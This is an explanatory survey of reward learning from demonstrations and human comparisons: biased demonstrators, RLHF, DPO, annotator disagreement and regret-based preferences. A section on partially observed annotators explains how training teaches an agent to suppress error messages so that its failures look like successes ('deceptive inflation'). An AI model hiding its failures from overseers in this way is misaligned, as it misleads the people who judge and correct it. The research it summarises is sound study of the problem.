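A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This could hold even when the learner assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor when the demonstrator actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Each simulated demonstrator in these tests had exactly one bias, but people have several at once, including some that researchers haven't yet identified.

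### Why a biased demonstrator can reveal more

Every type of imperfection in the table except prospect bias had at least one setting at which a learner with the correct model inferred the reward better than it could from a perfect demonstrator. Chan and colleagues had expected the perfect demonstrator to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 observed steps, an optimistic demonstrator was the most informative. The second most informative had the reverse of the illusion of control, treating unlikely outcomes as almost as probable as likely ones, and the third had Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

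Noise can help reveal the reward because how often a demonstrator makes each mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. A systematic bias can also help, even when the demonstrator never acts at random. In one grid, a perfect demonstrator always walks around a hole to reach a large reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. So only the short-sighted demonstrator's route shows whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or 0.

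In the driving simulator, a car had to merge between two slower cars while trying to keep its speed. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four weights, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. The log loss fell to 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four weights to two.

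The results below are from a second learning method, which produces a single estimate of the weights on several features of the drive. Cosine similarity is 1 when the estimated weights are proportional to the true ones. A return of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is what the car would get by driving straight ahead at a constant speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Cosine similarity to the true weights | Return from the learned reward |
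|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The reward learned from the driver with the longest horizon was badly wrong, with weights about 70 degrees from the true ones, but a car that optimised it still got 86% of the best return. The most accurate weights didn't produce the best driving. So in this task, the error in a learned reward was a poor guide to how much return the learner would lose by acting on it. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers started the search from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck at a poor solution.

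Chan and colleagues care about the reward itself because a learner may need it in other environments. They construct a set of new environments in which the best action depends on the exact size of a reward. In the original environment, a perfect demonstrator always pursues this reward, whatever its size, and so reveals nothing about the size, while a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals it completely.

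One suggestion is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but this would help only if the learner knew precisely how short-sighted they were being. Behaviour that is informative under the correct model is misleading under a wrong one, as in the example of the demonstrator who always takes.

### When the learner is wrong about the options

A person can also choose sensibly from a different set of options than the learner assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because they never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging and high prices.

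Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating a route across a grid containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set. The learner assumed Boltzmann rationality and was wrong about which routes were in that set. It had to infer how much the person disliked lava and each extra step. The researchers compared its return with that of a learner that knew the real set, and ran 24 trials for each of five classes of error.

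| Class | Could the person choose the best route? | Learner's error about the options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Includes options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Includes options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.06 |

The losses can be negative because a wrong set of options sometimes happens to make a learner more confident in the truth. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly because, in both classes, the person chooses the same route from either set, so swapping the sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average loss is zero, provided that each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. A researcher who always leaves options out doesn't meet that last condition,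 though the measured average of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from zero with 24 trials.

Class B3 is the dangerous one because its largest loss was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2, although its median loss was zero, as in every other class. The trial with that loss accounts for half of the total loss in the class, so the average of 2.06 is very imprecise. Of all these experiments, B3 comes closest to the pattern in the theorems, in which an error usually does no harm but occasionally makes the learner's conclusion almost completely wrong.

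For example, suppose a person can cross the grid by a route with five squares of lava or one with six, and picks the one with five. The learner uses β = 1 and starts out thinking it equally likely that each square of lava is worth −1 or +1 to the person. If it knew the two real options, it would conclude with 73% confidence that the person dislikes lava. Instead, it thinks the alternatives were a route with one square of lava and a route with none. The person then appears to have picked the route with the most lava, and the learner becomes 99.5% sure that they like it.

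Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. If the learner's set includes every option the person had, the person's choice can't be the worst in the set unless they had no alternative, which rules out class B3. But this may help only slightly. In the example above, adding the route with six squares of lava to the set lowers the learner's confidence that the person likes lava only from 99.5% to 98%.

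Another experiment tested a bias that people might really have. A person who hears that a square is "the goal" may consider only routes that end there, even if the best route avoids the lava and never reaches that square. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected the better route, and it lost 0.67, about three times the average for class B2. The learner had included all the options the person considered, so including too many options didn't prevent the loss.

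The options in the main experiment were random subsets of the routes that would be best under some reward. The averages therefore indicate which classes of error are more dangerous, but not how often people's real limitations fall into each class.

### Drivers who overlook hazards

A person may also leave out part of the situation when planning. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. Each driver weighs the benefit of noticing an object against the effort of keeping it in mind, and may also have a habit of ignoring certain objects, such as ice. In the simulated grid, reaching the destination gives a reward of 100, hitting a parked car gives −100 and ends the trip, and a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4.

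Suppose a driver doesn't see a patch of ice next to a parked car and goes straight over it, with a 20% chance of crashing. Going around the ice would have reduced the driver's reward by 2. A learner that assumes the driver saw the ice will infer that the driver accepted the risk to avoid losing 2, so a crash can reduce the reward by at most 10. A crash actually reduces it by 200, counting both the penalty and the missed reward for arriving. Banerjee and colleagues report that standard inverse reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to recover how such drivers make decisions.

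Their own method starts from a known reward and infers the driver's habits of attention. They simulated 1,000 drivers, observed 125 trips by each, and tried to recover three habits. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a penalty of only 10 if hit, more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Parked cars matter so much that drivers usually noticed them despite this tendency, so it rarely affected their behaviour. The biases with the most serious consequences may therefore be among the hardest to detect. Later tests used real road scenes from the Waymo dataset, but reinforcement learning agents did the driving, so these tests don't measure what human drivers overlook.

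*More Than Irrational* (2025) takes a similar approach to people with imperfect memory. It assumes that the person and the learner both know the true dynamics, and it says that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

### Language models as demonstrators

Some recent experiments use language models as the demonstrators. A researcher can give a language model the same choice as often as needed, which removes most of the sampling error. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses repeated choices to estimate the preferences of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the same statistical methods that economists use for human subjects.

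Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also tried to separate what a model prefers from how well it pursues it. They had language models play three games in which individual and shared interests conflict. They represented preferences as weights on the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They estimated these weights together with a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, and tendencies to choose inconsistently, repeat earlier actions or ignore the payoffs altogether. Because the outcomes are known and only a few weights on them have to be estimated, behaviour can reveal the discount factor here, which it generally can't in inverse reinforcement learning.

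This joint model predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning. When fitted to one game, it also had some success at predicting choices in the other two. Predicting choices in a different game is a more demanding test than predicting further choices in the same game, where a model can do well even if it represents a habit as a preference. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict how the language models played.

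But a model can predict choices correctly and still get the preferences wrong, and here there is no certain true reward to check against. The closest substitute is the instructions that Abels and colleagues gave the language models, which described 24 characters with different priorities. The inferred weights broadly matched these priorities, but the differences varied between games and between language models. A language model told to prioritise the environment may not have done so in every game, or the behavioural model may have inferred the wrong priorities from its choices, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

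## Learning from human comparisons

Companies that train language models usually learn a reward from people's choices between replies. They show people, called annotators, two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a number, and train the language model to write replies with high numbers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

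The learner again needs a model of how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

This Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to two options. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 compares a recording of somebody taking, which has a return of 1, with one of somebody waiting and then collecting, which has a return of 1.8. The annotator picks the second 69% of the time. The learner usually sets β to 1 and looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training in effect adjusts the rewards until the predicted win rates match the observed ones.

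### What comparisons of whole episodes reveal

Outside language models, annotators often compare trajectories, which are sequences of events in an environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to two kinds of change: potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and any change to the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

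The odds that annotators choose one trajectory over another reveal the difference between the two returns, just as a noisy demonstrator's choices reveal differences in value. The learner therefore knows every return up to a constant shared by all trajectories. Shaping lowers each return by the potential of the trajectory's starting state. This leaves all comparisons unchanged if every starting state has the same potential. Otherwise, comparing trajectories from starting states with different potentials reveals the difference.

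Comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations because they rule out next-state redistribution among outcomes that can occur. In the earlier gamble, rewards of 1 for both outcomes led to the same behaviour as rewards of 101 and −99. An annotator comparing the two outcomes directly would choose each half the time if both were worth 1, but would always choose the outcome worth 101 over the one worth −99.

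A reward learned from comparisons therefore remains valid when the transition probabilities change. A policy's value is its average return over trajectories, and the comparisons determine each of those returns, so only the probabilities need updating. This fails if the new dynamics allow transitions that were impossible before. Changing the discount factor is still dangerous, because the shaped rewards of 1, 90 and −98 give the same returns as the original rewards at a discount factor of 0.9 and fit the same comparisons.

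All of this depends on annotators making mistakes at exactly the assumed rate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with annotators who never make mistakes. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing gives -10. An annotator who compares outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether winning gives 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth taking only if winning gives more than 10, so these rankings aren't enough to determine the better option.

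This ambiguity is harmful in the training environment. Even a perfect judge of outcomes does not reveal the best action, which a perfect demonstrator would have shown. The learner could instead ask annotators to compare lotteries, such as the safe option against an even chance of winning or losing. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited error-free comparisons of lotteries over trajectories determine how policies are ranked.

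#### Short clips

Complete trajectories can be long, so researchers often show annotators short clips. If annotators could compare clips of any length, including a single step against an empty clip, their choices would determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. For example, comparing the collecting step with an empty clip would show whether its reward is 2 or −98.

Both clips usually have the same length, so the choices can't show whether a constant was added to the reward for every step. Knox and colleagues point out that this constant can change the best policy when episodes vary in length, as subtracting 1 from every reward did in the two-state problem. In a maze where the reward is -1 per step, adding 2 per step makes it best never to reach the exit.

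Knox and colleagues report that this problem was dramatic in their experiments. They suggest the problem may partly explain why researchers often give every episode the same length, which makes the constant harmless.

### Single replies

For a language model that answers one question, the prompt is the starting state, the reply is the only action, and the episode then ends. Annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, so the learner can add any number c(x) to the rewards of all replies to prompt x without changing how well the rewards fit the comparisons. This is potential shaping again, but with a different potential for each starting state.

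A reward model might give two replies to a cooking question rewards of 3 and 2, and two replies to a legal question rewards of 103 and 102, even if the language model is no better at law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model is not an absolute measurement device. A company that used the rewards to find the prompts its language model answers badly could therefore pick the wrong prompts. It can still safely use the rewards to train the language model, as long as it trains on each prompt in the usual way.

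#### Why the constant makes no difference to training

Companies usually charge the language model for moving away from the model it started as. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the new one and λ for the size of the charge. (Many papers write this as β, which here stands for the annotator's rationality.) For each prompt x, training tries to maximise

sum over y of π(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

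The penalty is called a KL penalty because the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for a reply and the old model's, averaged over the new model's replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the old one. Adding the same amount c(x) to the reward of every reply to a prompt x raises every policy's average reward on that prompt by c(x), because the probabilities of the replies add up to 1. The penalty doesn't change, so the best policy stays the same.

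We can also write down the best policy:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x, y) = λ log(π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x). If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π⋆. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is best. Adding c(x) multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / λ), which cancels.

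Suppose the starting model writes replies A and B equally often, and A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. At λ = 1, the best policy writes A with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.73. The probability is the same if the rewards are 11 and 10.

#### Why the scale does make a difference

Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 raises the probability of A to 0.88. Halving λ has the same effect, because the best policy depends only on r / λ. A wrong rationality parameter rescales the learned reward. This is harmless in ordinary planning, but here the learner weighs the reward against a penalty of fixed size, so rescaling the reward changes the policy.

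If the learner assumes β = 1 but the annotators really have β = 3, it will infer a gap of 3 instead of 1 and write A 95% of the time. If they have β = 0.2, it will write A 55% of the time. Both policies write the better reply more often than the other, but neither writes it the intended 73% of the time. This happens even on the prompts the annotators judged.

A company can try several values of λ and keep the one with the best results, but this can correct only an error that is the same for every prompt. Suppose annotators have β = 3 for arithmetic and β = 0.2 for legal advice. With any single λ, the language model will change much more on arithmetic than on law, even if the better reply is better by the same amount in both.

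#### Training without a reward model

The free constant also makes possible a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The formula for r(x, y) above contains λ log Z(x), which is hard to compute because it involves every possible reply. But this term is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reply's reward from another's. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends only on the policy and the starting model. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes, DPO uses this to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

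The shortcut assumes that the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the policy is more limited, DPO can reverse preferences and lower the average reward, even with unlimited data from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The result also depends on how often annotators compare each pair.

For example, suppose the true rewards are 1 for reply A, 0 for B and 3 for C, and the starting model writes all three equally often. The policy has one adjustable number, and raising it multiplies the odds of C over B and of B over A by the same factor. Comparisons of A with B push the number down, while comparisons of B with C push it up. If the two kinds are equally common, the number rises and C becomes the most likely reply. If nine in ten comparisons are between A and B, the number falls and C becomes the least likely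 reply, even though it has the highest reward. A separate reward model that could represent all three rewards would learn them correctly from either mix of comparisons.

### When annotators disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula describes one person, but companies pool the choices of many. Suppose 60% of annotators value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If each person almost always picks their favourite, A wins about 60% of the comparisons. The fitted reward is then higher for A by about log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, although B has the higher average value, at 4 compared with 0.6 for A.

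A language model that maximises only the fitted reward will always write A and give the annotators an average of 0.6 instead of 4. With the KL penalty at λ = 1 and a starting model that writes both equally often, it will write A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. At λ = 0.1, it will write A 98% of the time. The comparisons don't reveal the problem, because for any win rate, some gap between the two rewards would explain it.

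If both groups made mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with β = 1, the first would pick A only 73% of the time and the second almost never. A would then win 44% of comparisons, and the learner would correctly prefer B, but only by 0.25, far below the true average of 3.4. The gap is too small because a person who prefers B by 10 makes almost the same choices as one who prefers it by 5, since both pick B nearly every time.

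According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), many noisy comparisons by one person reveal that person's values up to a constant. But when the comparisons come from a mixture of unlabelled people, who may each contribute only one, the learner can't sort the people into groups and estimate each group's values separately.

#### The fitted reward follows a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if annotators compare all pairs of replies equally often, and there are unlimited comparisons, the learned rewards rank the replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that annotators choose it over the other replies. Ranking by Borda count is equivalent to a long-established voting rule that gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking.

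At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. If the prediction were too low for some reply, raising its reward would improve the fit. A reply with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. The rewards must therefore be in the same order as the observed average win rates.

An unpopular third reply can therefore change which of the other two gets the higher learned reward. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons and C in 60% of theirs, while B always beats C. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B gets the highest learned reward, about 0.3 above A. Without C, A would get the higher reward. People's choices about which replies to include and how often to compare each pair thus affect what the learner takes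 the annotators to want.

In this case, the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the data, because it implies that if A usually beats B and B always beats C, then A should nearly always beat C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models may explain every individual's choices but not the population's. Here, a Bradley–Terry model with a high β nearly fits each annotator's choices, but no Bradley–Terry model fits their combined choices.

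Disagreement among annotators can produce a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank three replies A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Every reply wins half its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles can also arise within one person, when different qualities decide different comparisons.

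Annotators may also gain by giving false answers. In the example with three replies, the 60% who want A could claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people could influence a deployed model this way, though an annotator would need to know roughly how others were answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the fitted reward to a hidden social welfare function, a rule that combines many people's interests into one ranking. DPO leaves out the reward model but doesn't settle whose preferences should count, so it has the same problem.

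#### What no method can recover from the choices

Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a more accurate one doesn't solve the problem. If the 40% valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, and still always picked their favourite, the comparisons would be identical, but the average value of B would be 0.04 and A would be better on average. Even a learner that knew about both groups and their sizes couldn't tell from the comparisons which option was better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone.

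Pairwise choices may not even show which kinds of annotator there are. Suppose half the annotators rank three replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. They then split evenly on every pair. The same would happen if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although everyone's second choice would be A instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of at least three replies. Such rankings would distinguish these two populations, but if annotators made no mistakes, the rankings still wouldn't show how strongly anyone preferred one reply to another.

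Fitting a reward to comparisons works better when people differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the departures from the average value are independent and have the same distribution for every reply, then under a mild further condition the learned reward ranks replies by average value, even if the errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The dangerous case is when a minority cares much more about particular replies than the majority does.

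They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The chatbot therefore learns from the fit to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users and seriously harms those who need the grant.

Whether the learner has made an error depends on what the reward should represent. Averaging people's values requires a common scale, which the comparisons don't provide. Averaging also gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. In the Pell Grant example, the case for siding with the minority is strong, but a company can't reach that conclusion from the choices alone.

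#### Mixing two instructions

The same problem arises when a company gives annotators different instructions and pools their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often each model rewarded the harmful reply more than a safe one.

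| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. This fits the theory, since a harmful reply can gain enough from its helpfulness to outweigh the votes against it. But jailbreaks are unusual prompts, and some of the failures may occur because the reward model scores replies to them poorly. The experiment also measured only which reply each reward model scored higher, not what a chatbot trained on it would write.

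### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

An annotator who watches a clip may judge more than the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first. Most people would probably prefer the second, because the driver does the right thing and ends up safe.

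Their alternative model assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, the total amount that its actions lose compared with the best available ones:

regret = sum over steps of [ V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a) ]

V⋆(s) is the value of the best action in state s. The probability of choosing a clip has the Bradley–Terry form, with negative regret in place of reward. The two models also treat luck differently. Someone who takes a gamble that loses on average, but happens to win, gets a high total reward but still incurs regret because the decision was bad.

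In theory, comparisons based on regret are more useful. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of them determines the set of optimal policies, even if annotators never make mistakes and the learner doesn't know the discount factor. In the example with the risk, annotators would prefer the risky choice to the safe one exactly when the risk was worth taking, whether or not it paid off.

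To find out how people actually judge, researchers taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step usually cost a small amount. The workers then compared pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who hadn't understood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

The regret model predicted these preferences modestly better, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. A model would get a loss of 0.57 if it gave each observed answer a probability of 57%, and 0.62 if it gave each one 54%. Both models therefore describe these people quite poorly, even in a task with stated rewards.

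The wrong model did less harm to planning. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, which Knox and colleagues define as at least 90% of the possible improvement over random actions. With between 18 and 91 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. However, the summed-reward model did worse than random without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to help it.

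#### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, the learner will mistake each action's negative regret for its reward. This quantity, Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), is the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of this mistake.

By the Bellman equation, the optimal advantage is E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V⋆(s′) − V⋆(s) ]. This is the true reward, shaped with V⋆ as the potential and averaged over next states. The learner's mistake therefore doesn't change the order of policies in the training environment. In the two-state problem, the learner would infer rewards of −0.8 for taking and 0 for both waiting and collecting. Waiting is still better by 0.8, but these rewards would not transfer to a low discount factor.

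Comparisons of equally long clips also leave undetermined a constant added to every reward, and this constant can make the mistake harmful in the training environment. Subtracting 1 from each of these rewards gives −1.8, −1 and −1. Waiting and then collecting is now worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, less than the −1.8 for taking, so the learner will take.

For single replies, comparing regrets is the same as comparing rewards, because the regret of a reply is V⋆(x) − r(x, y) and V⋆(x) is the same for all replies to the prompt. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard method for fine-tuning language models therefore follows from either preference model. The choice between the models could matter again if annotators judged separate steps of a long task, such as a few actions by an agent writing a program.

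### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Annotators often can't see everything that affects how good a result is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies annotators who see only a partial record of events. In its model, the annotator forms a belief about what happened and then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, using the expected return under that belief. A learner designed as if the annotator saw everything will infer how good each trajectory looks to the annotator instead of how good it is.

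In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program, CUDA. It can also suppress error messages. If only the driver appears in the log, the annotator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Suppose the annotator thinks these two cases are equally likely, and hiding a failure has a penalty of 1.

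| What happens after the driver | What the log shows | True return | Return as it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs CUDA | Both installations | 11 | 11 |
| The agent stops | Driver only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, with an error message | Driver and error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, with the error hidden | Driver only | −5 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an open attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. An attempt with errors hidden is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so training will teach the agent to hide errors. For a penalty of r, the agent learns to do this whenever the annotator's suspicion of a hidden failure is below 5 / (5 + r). At r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so even a fairly suspicious annotator would reward hiding errors.

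More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the annotator is 90% sure that a log with only the driver hides a failure, and CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should stop, for a return of 1. But the annotator would value stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, and would correctly value an open attempt at its expected return of −2.5. The agent will make the attempt to avoid suspicion, and its expected return will be 3.5 lower than if it had stopped.

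Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent's behaviour looks better than the optimal policy's, and annotators overestimate it by more. The agent need not intend to deceive. In overjustification, the agent gives up true reward so that annotators underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the annotator sees depends only on what happened, and no policy that looks best is actually optimal, then training must produce at least one of the two failures. The same is true of DPO.

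These failures occur in the environment where the learner collected its comparisons, and collecting more comparisons doesn't prevent them. They depend on the annotator not knowing how the agent behaves. An annotator who knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid errors would recognise a log that mentions only the driver as a failure. If annotators knew the exact policy and dynamics and reasoned perfectly, their judgements would be right on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

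#### When the learner knows what annotators believe

A learner that knows exactly what annotators see and believe can account for both, but ambiguity may remain. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only the average return of these two cases, weighted by the annotator's belief. If the annotator thinks the cases are equally likely, a return of 11 for both fits the comparisons as well as 1 without suppression and 21 with it. Under the second pair of returns, the agent should always suppress errors.

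Unlike potential shaping, this affects the returns themselves and can change the best policy in the training environment. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated cases where ordinary training failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

If no such ambiguity remains, the learner doesn't need to know the annotator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs then causes an error in the returns at most proportional to it. This bound grows quickly as the annotator's beliefs come closer to leaving some returns undetermined, and the theorem doesn't apply to the CUDA example. No such bound exists for a wrong discount factor in inverse reinforcement learning.

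## Ways to reduce the damage from a wrong behavioural model

A learner can correct for what annotators fail to see only if it has an accurate model of their beliefs. Correcting for other departures from the standard models likewise requires knowing what those departures are, but researchers seldom know exactly which biases a person has. One response is to have the learner infer both the biases and the reward from behaviour.

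### Learning the biases together with the reward

If the learner infers the behavioural model as well as the reward, its model is no longer misspecified, because the true one is among the candidates, but the ambiguity becomes much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that for every policy and every reward function, some behavioural model turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is short, because one possible model produces the policy whatever the reward is.

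Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state problem always waits and then collects. Any of these combinations of a behavioural model and a reward function explains the behaviour perfectly:

| Behavioural model | Taking | Waiting | Collecting | Best action by these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: maximises discounted return | 1 | 0 | 2 | Wait |
| Fully rational: picks the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wait |
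| Fully anti-rational: picks the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | Take |
| Indifferent: waits and collects whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

A learner that assumes the demonstrator is fully rational will copy everything the demonstrator does, including mistakes, while one that assumes the demonstrator is anti-rational will do the opposite.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments can reduce ordinary ambiguity, but it doesn't help identify the right behavioural model. Someone who tries to maximise the true reward behaves the same in every environment as someone who tries to minimise its negative.

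The possible loss is large. Suppose a learner has to press one of two buttons, with rewards between −1 and 1, and knows nothing about how the person's behaviour relates to those rewards. The learner could lose 2 by pressing the wrong button. It could still lose 1 by pressing each button half the time, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

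#### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few lines added to a program for the true explanation would compute the demonstrator's policy by applying the behavioural model to the reward. A few more lines would turn that policy into any of the three false explanations in the table. The shortest programs for the false explanations therefore can't be much longer than the one for the true explanation.

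The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably much longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann can only conjecture this difference in length, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. The argument also assumes an ordinary programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, a single symbol could stand for the true explanation.

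Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the true explanation from its negative, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other. The learner therefore needs an assumption about the person that it can't get from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They argue that because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, people must share such assumptions.

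#### What extra assumptions can achieve

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two methods for learning a person's biases. Both assume that the person plans the same way in similar environments. The first also assumes that the researcher knows the person's reward in some tasks. A neural network learns from those tasks how the person turns rewards into behaviour, and the learner uses the network to infer rewards in other tasks. The second method assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. The network starts by imitating a perfect planner, and the learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

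The experiments used twelve simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. One was perfect, five had biases such as hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The learner observed 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first method it also knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table gives the average return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return.

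| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes a perfect demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns biases from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that learns biases and rewards together | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes a perfect demonstrator | 96 | 48 | 72 |

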